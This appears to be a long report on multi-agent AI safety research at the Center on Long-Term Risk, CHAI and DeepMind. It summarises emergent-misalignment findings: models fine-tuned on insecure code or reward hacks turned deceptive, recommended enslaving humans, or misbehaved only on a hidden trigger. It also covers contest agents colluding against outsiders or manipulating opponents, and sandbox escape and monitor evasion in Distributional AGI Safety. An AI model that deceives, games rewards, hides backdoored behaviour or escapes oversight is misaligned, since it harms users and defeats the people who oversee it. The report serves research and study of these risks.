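The Center on Long-Term Risk ran short of money at the end of 2022. It cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30 percent, and staff took voluntary pay cuts so that the money would last six months. The center asked for at least $750,000 and ideally $3.18 million. It blamed unspecified "recent events", which may have meant the bankruptcy of FTX that November.

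The crisis passed quickly, and the center ended 2023 with a surplus of more than £1 million. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), people and organizations closely connected to the charity gave £1.63 million in 2023, or 54 percent of its donations. Their share fell to 21 percent in 2024.

Most of the fall in spending from 2024 to 2025 came from lower office costs rather than cuts to research. The center gave up its London premises at the end of 2024. Rent, maintenance, expected repairs and writing off improvements to the premises cost about £994,000 that year, or 42 percent of all spending, compared with £857,000 for staff. The 2025 budget set aside £153,000 for an office and £880,000 for employees.

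The Center on Long-Term Risk had planned to spend much more on staff. Its *CLR Budget 2024* allowed between £1.26 million and £1.70 million for employees. The average number of staff rose that year, but the number paid at least £60,000 fell from nine to five.

Leadership changed often. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) records that Clifton, until then a lead researcher, became executive director in August 2023. Four people ran operations in succession between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. Clifton stepped down in January 2025 and later joined the foundation's board. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor research director, but Taylor left in August 2025. Niels Warncke then led the work on language models. Clifton and Taylor both remained involved with the center, later becoming trustees.

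The departures did the most damage to field-building, the work of bringing new researchers into the area. The center took ten summer fellows in 2024, four in 2025 and eight in 2026. It said it had kept the 2025 group small to give each fellow better mentoring.

In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, the Center on Long-Term Risk asked donors for $400,000 in December 2025. The money would let it pay for one to three researchers on language models, one conceptual researcher, a community coordinator and computing power, while keeping a year's spending in reserve. Its *Team* page listed nine staff in November 2026, including a research community manager and six researchers, four of whom worked on language models.

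As of early December, the center does not seem to have published a year-end review for 2026. The closest substitutes are a summer update and *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* (DiGiovanni, 2026), which appeared on 20 November and covers only the bargaining work.

### From measuring conflict to studying personas

The center moved from game theory to language models in stages. In 2022 it started testing how models reason about cooperation. Taylor's 2024 research agenda then proposed measuring traits that could make conflict between AI systems more likely or more severe. The center now marks that agenda as superseded, and since 2025 it has run experiments on how bad traits arise and how training can prevent them.

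Its answer uses the idea of a persona, a stable character with its own dispositions that a language model can take on. A model learns from text by and about many kinds of people, in which certain traits tend to occur together. Later training strengthens one character, the helpful assistant. On this view, training that rewards a single trait can also bring out untrained traits that usually go with it.

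The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* gives two main reasons for the change. First, no particular route to an s-risk looks especially likely, so the center wanted findings that would be useful in many possible futures rather than research aimed at preventing one specific disaster. Second, it had started to worry about AI systems that would cause suffering without any conflict, out of spite, sadism or a wish to punish, which could be worse than the deaths an indifferent system might cause.

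### Emergent misalignment

The result that drew the most attention came from a collaboration, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models, meaning they trained finished models further on a small set of examples. In these examples, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. When asked about other subjects, the models sometimes recommended enslaving humanity, gave malicious advice or deceived the user, though none of the training examples concerned any of this.

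The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The same model could behave well on one attempt and badly on the next. A later version of the research, published in *Nature*, reported misaligned answers in as many as 50 percent of cases.

In a control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant still wrote insecure code, but the broad misalignment did not appear, so the apparent intention mattered more than the code. This fits the persona explanation, because someone who secretly sabotages a trusting user is more likely to be unpleasant in other ways than someone who helps with a class. In another experiment, the examples contained insecure code only when a particular trigger was present. The resulting model behaved badly only when given the trigger, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have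 found nothing wrong.

The center had a small part in this paper. Warncke was one of eight authors, and the first author, Jan Betley, worked at Truthful AI, another research group. Daniel Tan, another author, joined the center later in 2025, first as a summer fellow and then as an employee.

Taylor led a follow-up, *School of Reward Hacks*, with colleagues outside the center. They trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating on small, harmless tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in how a poem would be graded. After this training, GPT-4.1 wrote fantasies about becoming a dictator and encouraged users to poison their husbands. In a separate case study, the center trained GPT-4.1 on data with no bad behavior, only statements of unpopular taste in things like music and architecture. The model then gave misaligned answers 15.9 percent of the time. This result is harder to explain as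 the model learning to be a villain, unless it associates unpopular taste with an antisocial character.

### Inoculation prompting

The center contributed much more to the proposed remedy. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) had seven authors, six of whom were the center's staff or summer fellows. If training examples will teach a model a bad trait along with a useful one, the developer adds an instruction to each example that asks for the bad trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

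In the simplest demonstration, the training answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training would teach a model both habits. Tan and colleagues wanted only the capitals, so during training they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When the instruction was removed after training, the model answered in English but still in capitals. Their preferred explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

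The method also reduced emergent misalignment and protected models against hidden triggers planted in training data. The center reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and many others followed up on the work on emergent misalignment. Anthropic found that inoculation prompting prevents the misalignment that can result when a model learns to cheat during reinforcement learning. Anthropic did part of its work at the same time as the center, so the credit for the technique is not the center's alone. This is still the clearest case of a large AI company working on the same practical method as one of these small organizations.

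Later studies from the center found that instructions similar to the one used in training can bring the unwanted trait back, and that the method can also weaken the wanted trait. One 2026 study found that some of the apparent benefit comes from the difference between the training and test instructions, which can mislead researchers who do not control for it. When the center varied the wording during training, both the wanted and unwanted traits carried over more. A newer version mixes in safe examples without the instruction. Similar instructions then brought out the unwanted trait no more than they did after training on clean data. A pool of only 5 percent safe examples was enough when repeated until it made up a quarter of the training.

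The idea of personas has also spread beyond the center. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an Anthropic paper, argues that users of an AI assistant are interacting with something like a character in a story. It recommends adding positive examples of AI characters to training data. Anthropic has far more staff and computing power than the center, so its interest supports the center's choice of subject but also makes the center's contribution less necessary.

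### Can competition teach spite?

The research closest to both the old and the new agenda is about whether training in competitive games makes a model spiteful. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Taylor £74,344 for work on spite and other goals that concern someone else's welfare, and the Foresight Institute also contributed. The first part covered whether a model exposed to more behavior consistent with a goal early in training is more likely to acquire that goal during later reinforcement learning. The second part dealt with constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

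In these games, selfish and spiteful agents behave the same way. If two players divide 10 points, each point one gains is a point the other loses, so an agent that wants as many points as possible makes the same moves as one that wants to beat its opponent by as much as possible. Training therefore rewards both equally.

The difference appears only outside such games. Suppose the trained agent can choose between 5 points for each player and 4 points for itself with none for the other. A selfish agent takes the 5, but an agent that cares about its lead takes the 4, giving up 1 point to deprive the other player of 5.

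Spite would also undermine safe Pareto improvements. In the earlier example, an agent that subtracts the other side's payoff from its own would value the original clash at −10 − (−10) = 0 and the milder clash at −2 − (−2) = 0, so it would have no reason to agree to the milder one. An agent that cared even more about hurting the other side would prefer the original clash.

Developers could therefore use the experiments to decide whether to worry about training AI systems on zero-sum competition, which is common because games with winners and losers are easy to score. But the center still described the work as unpublished in December 2025, four months after Taylor left, and its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists no paper on it among its publications.

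### The same concern, but a different problem

The center presents its work on personas as a new way to pursue its old goal. Its newer agenda argues that malicious personas matter more for s-risks than other topics in AI safety do, and *A Case for Model Persona Research* adds that preventing them probably also lowers the risk of extinction. The center had been concerned with spite since at least 2023, when Clifton and two colleagues wrote about how to make AI systems less spiteful. It says the 2020 agenda still influences its priorities, especially on safe Pareto improvements.

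The center's goal has stayed the same, but this is a major change for multi-agent safety. Emergent misalignment is a failure of one model talking to one user. Even if it were solved completely, the two agents in the table would have the same reasons to fight, since neither is malicious. The center's argument that persona research is useful in many possible futures is reasonable, but it could justify almost any basic research on language models. Its publications in the first half of 2026 were mostly about controlling which traits a model learns, whatever those traits are. The center then decided to focus on malevolent personas, which would bring the work closer to s-risks again.

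The change was probably still a good decision for the center. Its theoretical work on conflict attracted little attention in 2022, but in 2025 large laboratories were following up on its work on language models. A small charity learns more from research that others test and criticize. However, the change leaves fewer people to work on bargaining, which few other groups study.

That work has also moved more slowly than planned. At the end of 2025, the center intended to turn its ideas into specific requests to AI companies. It held a workshop on them in February 2026, where outside guests stressed the need for clearer theory and for tests that catch plainly bad behavior in models. The April agenda put those tests first and postponed any push for expensive changes to AI training. By summer, the center reported that "very limited capacity" was holding the work back. In August it ran a four-week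 online course, partly to find potential hires.

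## What multi-agent research came out of the Center for Human-Compatible AI?

Multi-agent research has been a sideline at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), whose main subject is how one AI system can serve human preferences. In 2022, a team led by Andrew Critch proved that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Nobody at Berkeley seems to have continued this work after he cut his time there to one day a week. About a fifth of the core publications CHAI listed for 2023 were multi-agent, but professors at Michigan and Cornell co-wrote most of those.

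### One person and one machine

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, founded CHAI in 2016 to replace what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective its designers specified. In CHAI's alternative, the machine aims to help people get the future they prefer. It starts out uncertain about their preferences and learns them from their behavior.

The basic "assistance game" has one human and one robot. If the human reaches for the off switch, the robot takes this as evidence that its plan is bad and lets the human switch it off. This protection fails if the robot wrongly becomes certain that it knows what the human wants.

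In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) acknowledged that the model leaves out much of the danger. He credited ARCHES with showing that interactions among independent AI systems were a major and understudied risk, and said the topic would be a significant part of CHAI's future research.

Coefficient Giving gave the center its opening grant of $5.6 million, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Russell's reports from 2020 and 2023 describe the center's support as gifts from organizations and individuals. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity Critch founded, also helps by employing Russell's assistant.

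CHAI is about as large as it was when the Cooperative AI Foundation started. In September 2020, CHAI had nine faculty members, around 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and five staff. In September 2026, its *Our People* page listed ten faculty members, 21 graduate students, seven research fellows, six other researchers and three staff. The true numbers may be lower, because some entries are out of date, including one that describes a student who arrived in 2022 as a first-year.

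### Several people, one assistant

A robot that serves several people has to find out what each of them wants, and each has a reason to mislead it. Gibbard's theorem, a result about voting, shows how hard this is to avoid. Any voting procedure that doesn't involve chance will sometimes reward a voter for voting insincerely, unless one person dictates the result or only two results are possible.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, looked for a way to discourage people from misleading a robot about their preferences, by having them show those preferences through work. In their game, the humans first choose among several options and keep what they earn. The robot watches, then acts to maximize the sum of everyone's payoffs. To mislead the robot, a person has to choose an option she likes less and accept the lower payoff.

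In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang (2020) called such a game "collegial" if people earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. In a sufficiently collegial game, each person does best by working honestly, whatever the others do.

Whether Ann gains by misleading the robot depends on how they split the work. As a made-up example, suppose that by misleading it she loses 1 point for every hour she works and gains 2 points for every hour the robot works. If she works ten hours and the robot works four, she would lose 10 points and gain 8, so she is honest. If the robot works six hours instead, she would gain 12 points, so she does better by misleading it.

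The method is therefore least useful for the AI systems that cause the most concern. A very capable system would do nearly all the work, so people would lose little by misleading it. The robot also adds up everyone's payoffs, which raises the scaling problem that Ariel Procaccia later studied at Harvard.

### Programs that read each other's code

Critch also worked on open-source game theory, the study of agents that can read each other's code before they act. Software agents could do this literally, and companies do something similar when they read each other's bylaws. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) worked out what happens when such programs play the prisoner's dilemma once. In the two-farm example, cooperating means restraining the pump and defecting means pumping hard.

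Each program receives the other's code and searches through every string of text up to *k* characters long, looking for a valid proof of what the other will do. Two of the designs are mirror images:

- CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Otherwise it cooperates.
- DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. Otherwise it defects.

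Against a program that always defects, a CUPOD with a proof limit *k* of 10 characters cooperates and loses out, because no proof of defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

When *k* is large, two CUPODs defect against each other and two DUPOCs cooperate. This is the opposite of what one would expect, because CUPOD looks like the friendlier design. It never defects against a program that cooperates, whereas DUPOC guarantees only that no opponent can take advantage of it.

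| Pair | Outcome when *k* is large | Payoffs in the two-farm example |
|---|---|---|
| CUPOD and CUPOD | Both defect | 1, 1 |
| DUPOC and DUPOC | Both cooperate | 3, 3 |
| DUPOC and CUPOD | Unproved; the conjecture is that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates | 5, 0 if the conjecture is right |

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty members what two DUPOCs would do against each other. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 percent guessed that the programs would defect. The usual reasoning is that the first program must prove that the second will find a proof that the first will find a proof, and so on forever. On this reasoning, no finite proof could contain the whole chain, so both searches would fail and both programs would defect.

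A result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem shows why this reasoning is wrong. The theorem says that if a proof system can prove "this statement is true if it has a proof", then it can prove the statement itself. If the statement "these two DUPOCs will cooperate" had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The programs' code is enough to prove this, so by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof. Critch had shown in 2019 that a version of the theorem holds for proofs of limited length, so when *k* is large enough the programs find the proof and cooperate.

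The proof avoids the endless chain by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." If the programs verify the sentence, they can then verify that they will cooperate, and this makes them cooperate. The sentence is therefore true. This argument is itself a proof of the sentence, so the programs can verify it, and they cooperate.

The same logic leads two CUPODs to defect against each other. A proof that they will defect would make them defect, so such a proof exists, and they find it.

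Two farmers who installed DUPOC would each earn 3 instead of 1 in a single season, even with no water authority to fine them and no later seasons in which to retaliate. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had described a simpler program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so any small difference in the code would end the cooperation. DUPOC cooperates with a wide range of programs, including ones in other programming languages, as long as it can verify that they will cooperate, which gives other designers a reason to write code that is easy to check.

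The result also holds when the programs act with some randomness. If each program cooperates with probability *q* after finding a proof that the other will cooperate with at least that probability, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1. For *q* = 0.95, that is at least 90 percent.

The theorems suggest that openness can backfire for companies or governments. Two institutions may get along because neither understands the other well enough to predict betrayal, and may turn on each other once they can predict it. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to first adopt a DUPOC-like policy of cooperating once they know the other side will. The theorems apply to institutions only by analogy, since a company's culture isn't a program and nobody can prove theorems about it.

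The theory is also a long way from current AI agents. Searching every possible string takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so a practical version would need a much more efficient search. Critch and colleagues expected that an ordinary computer could run such a version, but left this as one of ten open problems. It is also hard to prove what a language model will do from the billions of numbers inside it. Critch and colleagues argued that their results should apply to any agent with sufficiently general reasoning, but their paper contains proofs and no experiments.

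### Partners who share a goal

CHAI's third line of multi-agent work concerns agents that share a goal but still have to coordinate. Scott Emmons and colleagues, including Critch and Russell, studied teams whose members share one payoff and all use the same strategy. Their 2022 paper, *For learning in symmetric teams, local optima are global Nash equilibria*, showed that if no small change to the shared strategy would help the team, no member can help it by changing strategy alone.

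Coordinating with unfamiliar partners is harder. An agent that has trained only with copies of itself may learn always to pass on the left, then collide with the first person who keeps to the right. CHAI's publication list includes papers on this problem from 2019 onward. Early ones tested agents with real people, who were more complicated than simple models allow, though Russell reported that progress was still possible. A 2021 paper was about evaluating the robustness of collaborative agents. In 2023 Niklas Lauffer and colleagues asked how little an agent needs to know about its partner to coordinate as well as possible.

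This research would make AI systems better colleagues, but it would not help the two farms, whose interests conflict.

### How much of the output was multi-agent

CHAI's publication list runs through 2023. The count below covers every 2023 entry under CHAI's six core research topics and follows CHAI's own sorting by topic.

| Core topic | Entries for 2023 |
|---|---|
| Value alignment and learning what people want | 22 |
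| Multi-agent perspectives and applications | 19 |
| Foundations of rational agency and causality | 16 |
| Models of human cognition | 13 |
| Human-robot cooperation | 8 |
| Models of limited or imperfect rationality | 7 |
| **Total** | **85** |

By this rule, 22 percent of the entries were multi-agent. That excludes roughly 80 entries on general AI capabilities from 2023, which would cut the share to about 11 percent. CHAI also sorted the entries imperfectly. For example, it put both papers on assistants with several principals under human-robot cooperation.

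The 22 percent overstates how much of this work Berkeley did. Of the 19 multi-agent entries, 14 have Michael Wellman of Michigan or Joseph Halpern or Bart Selman of Cornell as a co-author. CHAI had branches at both universities, so the papers belong on its list, but many have little to do with AI safety. Their subjects include payment fraud, blockchains and how computers in a network reach agreement when some of them fail. One of the other five entries is about using games to study the human mind.

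*Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) lists multi-agent cooperation as one of five themes in the year's publications. That seems a fair description of the topic's place at CHAI. It never became as central as Russell had suggested it might in his 2020 report.

### After Critch's move to Encultured AI

Critch worked full-time at CHAI from 2017 to 2021 and moved to Encultured AI in spring 2022. He co-authored two of the papers listed under CHAI's multi-agent heading for 2021, two for 2022 and none for 2023. The 2022 papers probably rest mostly on earlier work. The one on code-reading programs appeared only a few months after he left full-time research, and Russell had mentioned results on symmetric games, the subject of the other, in 2020. Critch continued to work on safety at Berkeley, and in 2023 he and Russell published a classification of large-scale risks from AI.

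His co-authors Michael Dennis and Emmons moved on as well, both joining DeepMind after finishing their doctorates. None of the 19 multi-agent titles from 2023 is about programs that read each other's code.

Students have continued other parts of the multi-agent work. CHAI lists Lauffer, who studies cooperation between people and AI systems, and Michelle Li, who works on multi-agent learning to support that cooperation. Mark Bedaywi's research is the closest to the questions of 2020. He has worked on combining people's preferences fairly and is interested in the game theory of persuasion and agreement.

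The foundation also supports Karim Abdel Sadek, who started his doctorate at CHAI in 2025, with a PhD fellowship. However, he describes his current work as learning human preferences and understanding how AI systems generalize, which is closer to CHAI's original subject than to Critch's. The foundation also gave a research grant to Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine. Levine is at Berkeley but is not on CHAI's faculty list.

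CHAI has probably contributed more to the field through people who work elsewhere. Four of the foundation's first 17 published grants, totaling about $1.1 million, went to projects led or co-led by people with ties to CHAI. Wellman is on CHAI's faculty, its list of papers includes Halpern's, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Dorsa Sadigh are former students who now run research groups at MIT and Stanford.

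## What did DeepMind build for multi-agent research, and how did its focus change?

DeepMind built two testbeds that measure how well AI agents deal with unfamiliar partners. Melting Pot (2021) tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, and Concordia (2023) tests agents that run on language models. DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation held a public contest on each, and both contests revealed more about how hard cooperation is to measure than about how to produce it. By 2025 some of the company's researchers were instead studying what rules would keep a large population of agents safe when the agents belong to many owners.

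### Melting Pot

DeepMind built Melting Pot to test how well learning agents handle unfamiliar situations. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a maker of self-driving cars, which can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic and needs them to drive well in both cases. Tests of multi-agent learning at the time did not focus mainly on unfamiliar situations, partly because building a new test world takes about as much work as making a new computer game. Melting Pot creates new tests by keeping the world and changing the other players, which works because each player is part of the environment that the others face. The first version had more than 80 tests.

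Each test combines a "substrate" (the game's map, objects and physical rules) with a "background population" of bots that DeepMind trained in advance to behave in particular ways. Developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but never with those bots. During the test, the agents interact with the bots for the first time and receive no further training.

In Clean Up, one of the games, players earn rewards by picking berries, which stop growing if a river gets too dirty. This creates a social dilemma, because cleaning the river helps everyone but takes time away from picking. Suppose a developer trains seven agents together, and they do very well with two always cleaning and five always picking. In the test, one of the pickers joins six bots that clean only when they see another player cleaning. Nobody starts cleaning, so the berries stop growing and the picker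 earns almost nothing. If it had cleaned first, the bots would have joined in, and it could then have picked berries with them.

This is a "visitor" test, where the agent is in the minority and has to fit in with local habits. In a "resident" test, the developer's agents are the majority and a few bots join them. Another test fills every place with copies of one agent to find out what happens if everyone behaves as it does; seven copies of the picker, for example, would ruin the river.

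The score is the average reward of the developer's agents, excluding the bots. In a made-up resident test, five agents collect 40, 40, 30, 20 and 20 berries, and two bots collect 10 each. The score is 150/5 = 30. If the agents drove the bots away and took their 20 berries, the score would rise to 34, even though the seven players together would have no more berries than before. Leibo and colleagues suggested also recording how the bots fare, as a secondary measure, because harm to the bots may indicate how agents would affect people.

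Surprisingly, in the early results, agents trained to maximize the whole group's reward often did worse with unfamiliar agents than those trained to maximize their own reward. A plausible reason is that agents trained only with partners that work for the group never learn to deal with one that doesn't.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept the same method and added roles, so that players in one game can have different parts. The suite now has more than 50 games and 250 tests.

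### The 2023 contest

The first contest took place at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that it drew more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. The sponsors, DeepMind and the foundation, offered $10,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 worth of computing for groups that were underrepresented or had too little computing of their own. Entrants submitted agents for four games, including Clean Up. They could practice on 22 public tests, but the final ranking depended on 51 hidden ones. Twenty-three teams reached the final stage, and eight of them beat the best score from earlier methods.

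The winning entry used handwritten rules for each of the four games instead of learning. Its makers watched where the agents lost points and improved the rules, which included a way to tell teammates from outsiders. This was a clever way to win, but the field learned little from it about training agents to cooperate.

High-scoring agents often left the bots badly off, as in the example where the score rose from 30 to 34. In one recording of a territory game, two agents from the same team worked together to kill the only outsider and then shared the land peacefully. The top two teams did very well in some games and very badly in others, which the average score didn't show.

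A later analysis, *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), made the results look even weaker. It labeled each test with the kinds of cooperation it required and estimated how good each entry was at them. The top entries were more likely to score well on tests that required no cooperation, and some low-scoring entries were better cooperators. Leibo and Rakshit Trivedi, who had helped run the contest, co-wrote the analysis, so it was partly self-criticism. The organizers had already concluded that they should have ranked the entries game by game and also counted the welfare of the bots.

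The contest was still useful because it exposed a weakness in the scoring that its designers had noticed two years earlier but underestimated. A company that chose agents by the same score could have ended up with agents that cooperate only with each other.

### Concordia

Concordia replaces the programmed game world with a "game master", an idea from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where players announce what they want to do and the game master decides what happens. Language models play both the characters and the game master. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024), which compares Concordia with reinforcement learning, describes the cycle. A character receives an observation in plain English and writes what it will try to do. The game master decides whether the attempt succeeds, records the event, and tells the characters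 what they now observe. It also advances the clock and tracks quantities, according to *Doing Things with Words* (2025).

The contest paper excerpts a haggling scene set in a town called Fruitville. Maeve is selling apples to Linnea and admits they are a bit bruised, but says they would make a delicious pie. She says she paid two coins apiece and would take one and a half. Linnea offers one, and they agree on Maeve's counteroffer of one and a quarter. A language model's summary of the scene praises Maeve's patience and her "pragmatic agreement". But if she really paid two coins, she probably sold at a loss. She may have been bluffing about the cost, a possibility the summary does not mention.

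The score depends on the result of the haggling. Suppose an apple costs the seller 1 coin and the buyer can resell it for 3. At a price of 2, each gains 1. Any price between 1 and 3 leaves both better off, and without a deal neither gains anything. A stubborn seller may lose the sale, and one who is too eager to please gives most of the gain to the buyer.

Concordia's characters start with whatever their language model learned about bargaining, promises and manners, whereas agents in Melting Pot's Clean Up start without knowing what the river is for, and researchers observe whether cooperation develops. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), which introduced Concordia, stresses that the characters are neither reinforcement learners nor rational maximizers. Concordia is much more flexible than Melting Pot because a researcher can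 describe a new situation in words. But its game master is also a language model and can be wrong about what happened, while the river in Clean Up follows programmed rules.

DeepMind released version 2.0 of Concordia in the summer of 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation announced it on 21 August, when an update, version 2.1.0, was already out, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia*. Groups outside DeepMind use the software. The United Nations University built a web application for people who cannot write code, which anyone may now use and change, according to the university's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026). This is good evidence that Concordia is useful for simulating societies, but not that anyone relies on it to make AI safer.

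### The 2024 contest

The second contest moved from reinforcement learning to language models.

| | Melting Pot, 2023 | Concordia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 600 | 197 |
| Teams in the final evaluation | 23 | 25 |
| Hidden tests | 51 | 14 |
| Teams above the best baseline | 8 | 15 |

The contest's 197 participants made 878 submission attempts. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, the main aim was to build a community of researchers, and contestants received $33,000 in computing support. Every agent had to run on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that rich teams could not buy a better one. Contestants wrote the code around the model, which controlled what the agent kept in memory and which questions the model answered before the agent acted.

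Besides haggling, there were four kinds of scene: friends choosing a pub, workers deciding whether to strike, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The organizers designed most of the scenes so that an agent could do well only by finding ways to benefit others too.

Fifteen entries ranked above the best baseline, a simple "rational agent", but the lowest of them led it by only 3 points. The ranking used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and on the usual Elo scale a 3-point lead means coming out ahead in 50.4 percent of comparisons. The top entry led by 111 points, or about 65 percent of comparisons. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*) also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences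 between scenes, and found that only five entries performed significantly better than the baseline.

The ranking was not very stable either. The five best entries and the baseline played each other in a final round. The entry that had led the first round came last by Elo, below the baseline. Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, had been fourth and won. His agent looked for common ground between the others while taking its own expected profit into account.

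On a scale where 1 is the best possible result in a scene, the average agent scored 0.43. Scenes that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The top agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behavior. That weakness matters most for safety, because a group that cannot restrain a selfish member will struggle to keep any agreement. Entrants also found that their agents would say one thing in conversation and then do another.

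These findings are mostly about one small model from 2024. Gemma sometimes produced irrelevant text, and the organizers changed the evaluation model partway through, which disrupted entrants' comparisons. Several teams scored much higher during practice than in the final, perhaps because they had tuned their agents to the practice scenes. The same tests might well give different results with models from late 2026.

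### How a ranking rewards spite

Some entrants complained that Elo scores did not always match their idea of cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld explained a related problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (July 2026). If a tournament rewards rank, even a selfish agent has a reason to act spitefully. For example, an agent 2 points behind a rival can overtake it by giving up 1 point to make the rival lose 5.

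Oesterheld's solution is to split the entrants into two groups. Each agent plays only against agents in the other group, and the organizers rank it only within its own. Since no agent competes for rank with the agents it plays, an agent can't improve its rank by harming an opponent. But each agent meets only about half as many opponents, so its score is less reliable. Outsiders could also merge the two rankings, which would restore the incentive to harm opponents.

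He was writing about tournaments in general, and he thinks the effect is small in simple prisoner's dilemmas. It should be larger in contests with few players and in complicated games, which give a player more ways to hurt a rival while losing little. The final round of the Concordia contest had both features. Smith and colleagues do not discuss spite, so it is unclear whether any agent acted on this incentive. At least one team did think in these terms. It called its entry "peace_agent" and designed it to manipulate its opponents' reasoning in what the team described as a "zero-sum competitive environment". The organizers had built the scenes not to be zero-sum, but the team's description was partly right, because only one agent can come first.

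### From training agents to setting rules for them

Both testbeds are for a developer who wants to build a more cooperative agent. DeepMind's newer work is about agents that many developers have built separately, and the rules and systems those agents share. *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced Google DeepMind's part in a $10 million joint call for research. It lists four priorities, none of which is training agents to cooperate: realistic testbeds, how groups of agents gain abilities or become unstable, systems for identity and reputation, and monitoring agents in use.

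In the announcement, DeepMind also says that it had focused on individual models for the past decade. Since it published Melting Pot in 2021, this suggests that multi-agent research had been a small part of its work.

*Virtual Agent Economies* set out the new approach in September 2025. It classifies economies of AI agents by whether someone designed them or they arose on their own, and by how easily they affect the outside economy. Without intervention, the likely result is an undesigned economy with no real boundary. The alternative is a "sandbox", a separate market with controlled links to the outside world, where developers could test agents for risky sectors before releasing them.

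### Distributional AGI Safety

Three months later, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) turned the sandbox into a safety proposal in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that can do together what none of them can do alone. Most safety research assumes that it will first appear as a single system, which its developer could test before release.

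Their example is a financial report. One agent manages the job, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze the trends. None of them could produce the report alone. Dividing work among specialists also makes economic sense, because the most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks and businesses will often choose a cheaper specialist that is good enough. Shared standards that let agents find and communicate with each other make it easier to combine their skills.

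If enough agents join, the network could gradually become able to do almost anything. People might not notice right away, because no company would have built it and testing agents one at a time wouldn't detect it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want monitors to watch for groups that solve problems no member could solve alone, and for tight clusters of agents that could become an "intelligence core".

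Their safeguards come in four layers, so that one can catch what another misses:

- **Market design.** Agents trade inside a sandbox, under identities tied to legal owners. They put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if they behave maliciously or negligently. Automatic brakes slow or stop trading when activity becomes dangerous.
- **Safety of each agent.** An agent must pass tests of alignment and of resistance to manipulation before it may enter, and authorized people must be able to stop it.
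- **Monitoring.** Independent overseers look for unusual patterns, using some measures that the agents don't know about and so cannot easily avoid triggering.
- **Law and regulation.** Rules on liability, insurance and monopoly apply from outside. One option is licensed private auditors who compete to certify agents, an idea that Gillian Hadfield, who now chairs the foundation's trustees, helped develop.

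The market layer also includes taxes on harm to others. On the two farms, such a tax would work like the water authority's fine, except that the tax would equal the harm done. When Farm A pumps hard, B loses 3 if B restrains and 4 if B pumps hard too. Both amounts are above 2, so a tax of either size would make restraint the better choice for A.

Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single powerful AI system, because overseers can observe transactions between agents more easily than a system's internal reasoning.

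### Objections to the plan

Tomašev and colleagues admit several of the difficulties. A sandbox is valuable only if the agents in it can affect the real world, but any channel that allows this could also let them escape. People could approve each important action, but a capable network might manipulate them or overwhelm them with requests. Agents have since attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's tests, which shows that leaks are a practical problem.

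Safety checks also make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. The proposed remedy is a safety certificate that customers would pay extra for. This works only if customers bear some of the harm a careless agent causes, or if a regulator requires certificates. Nothing yet requires agents to trade inside a sandbox.

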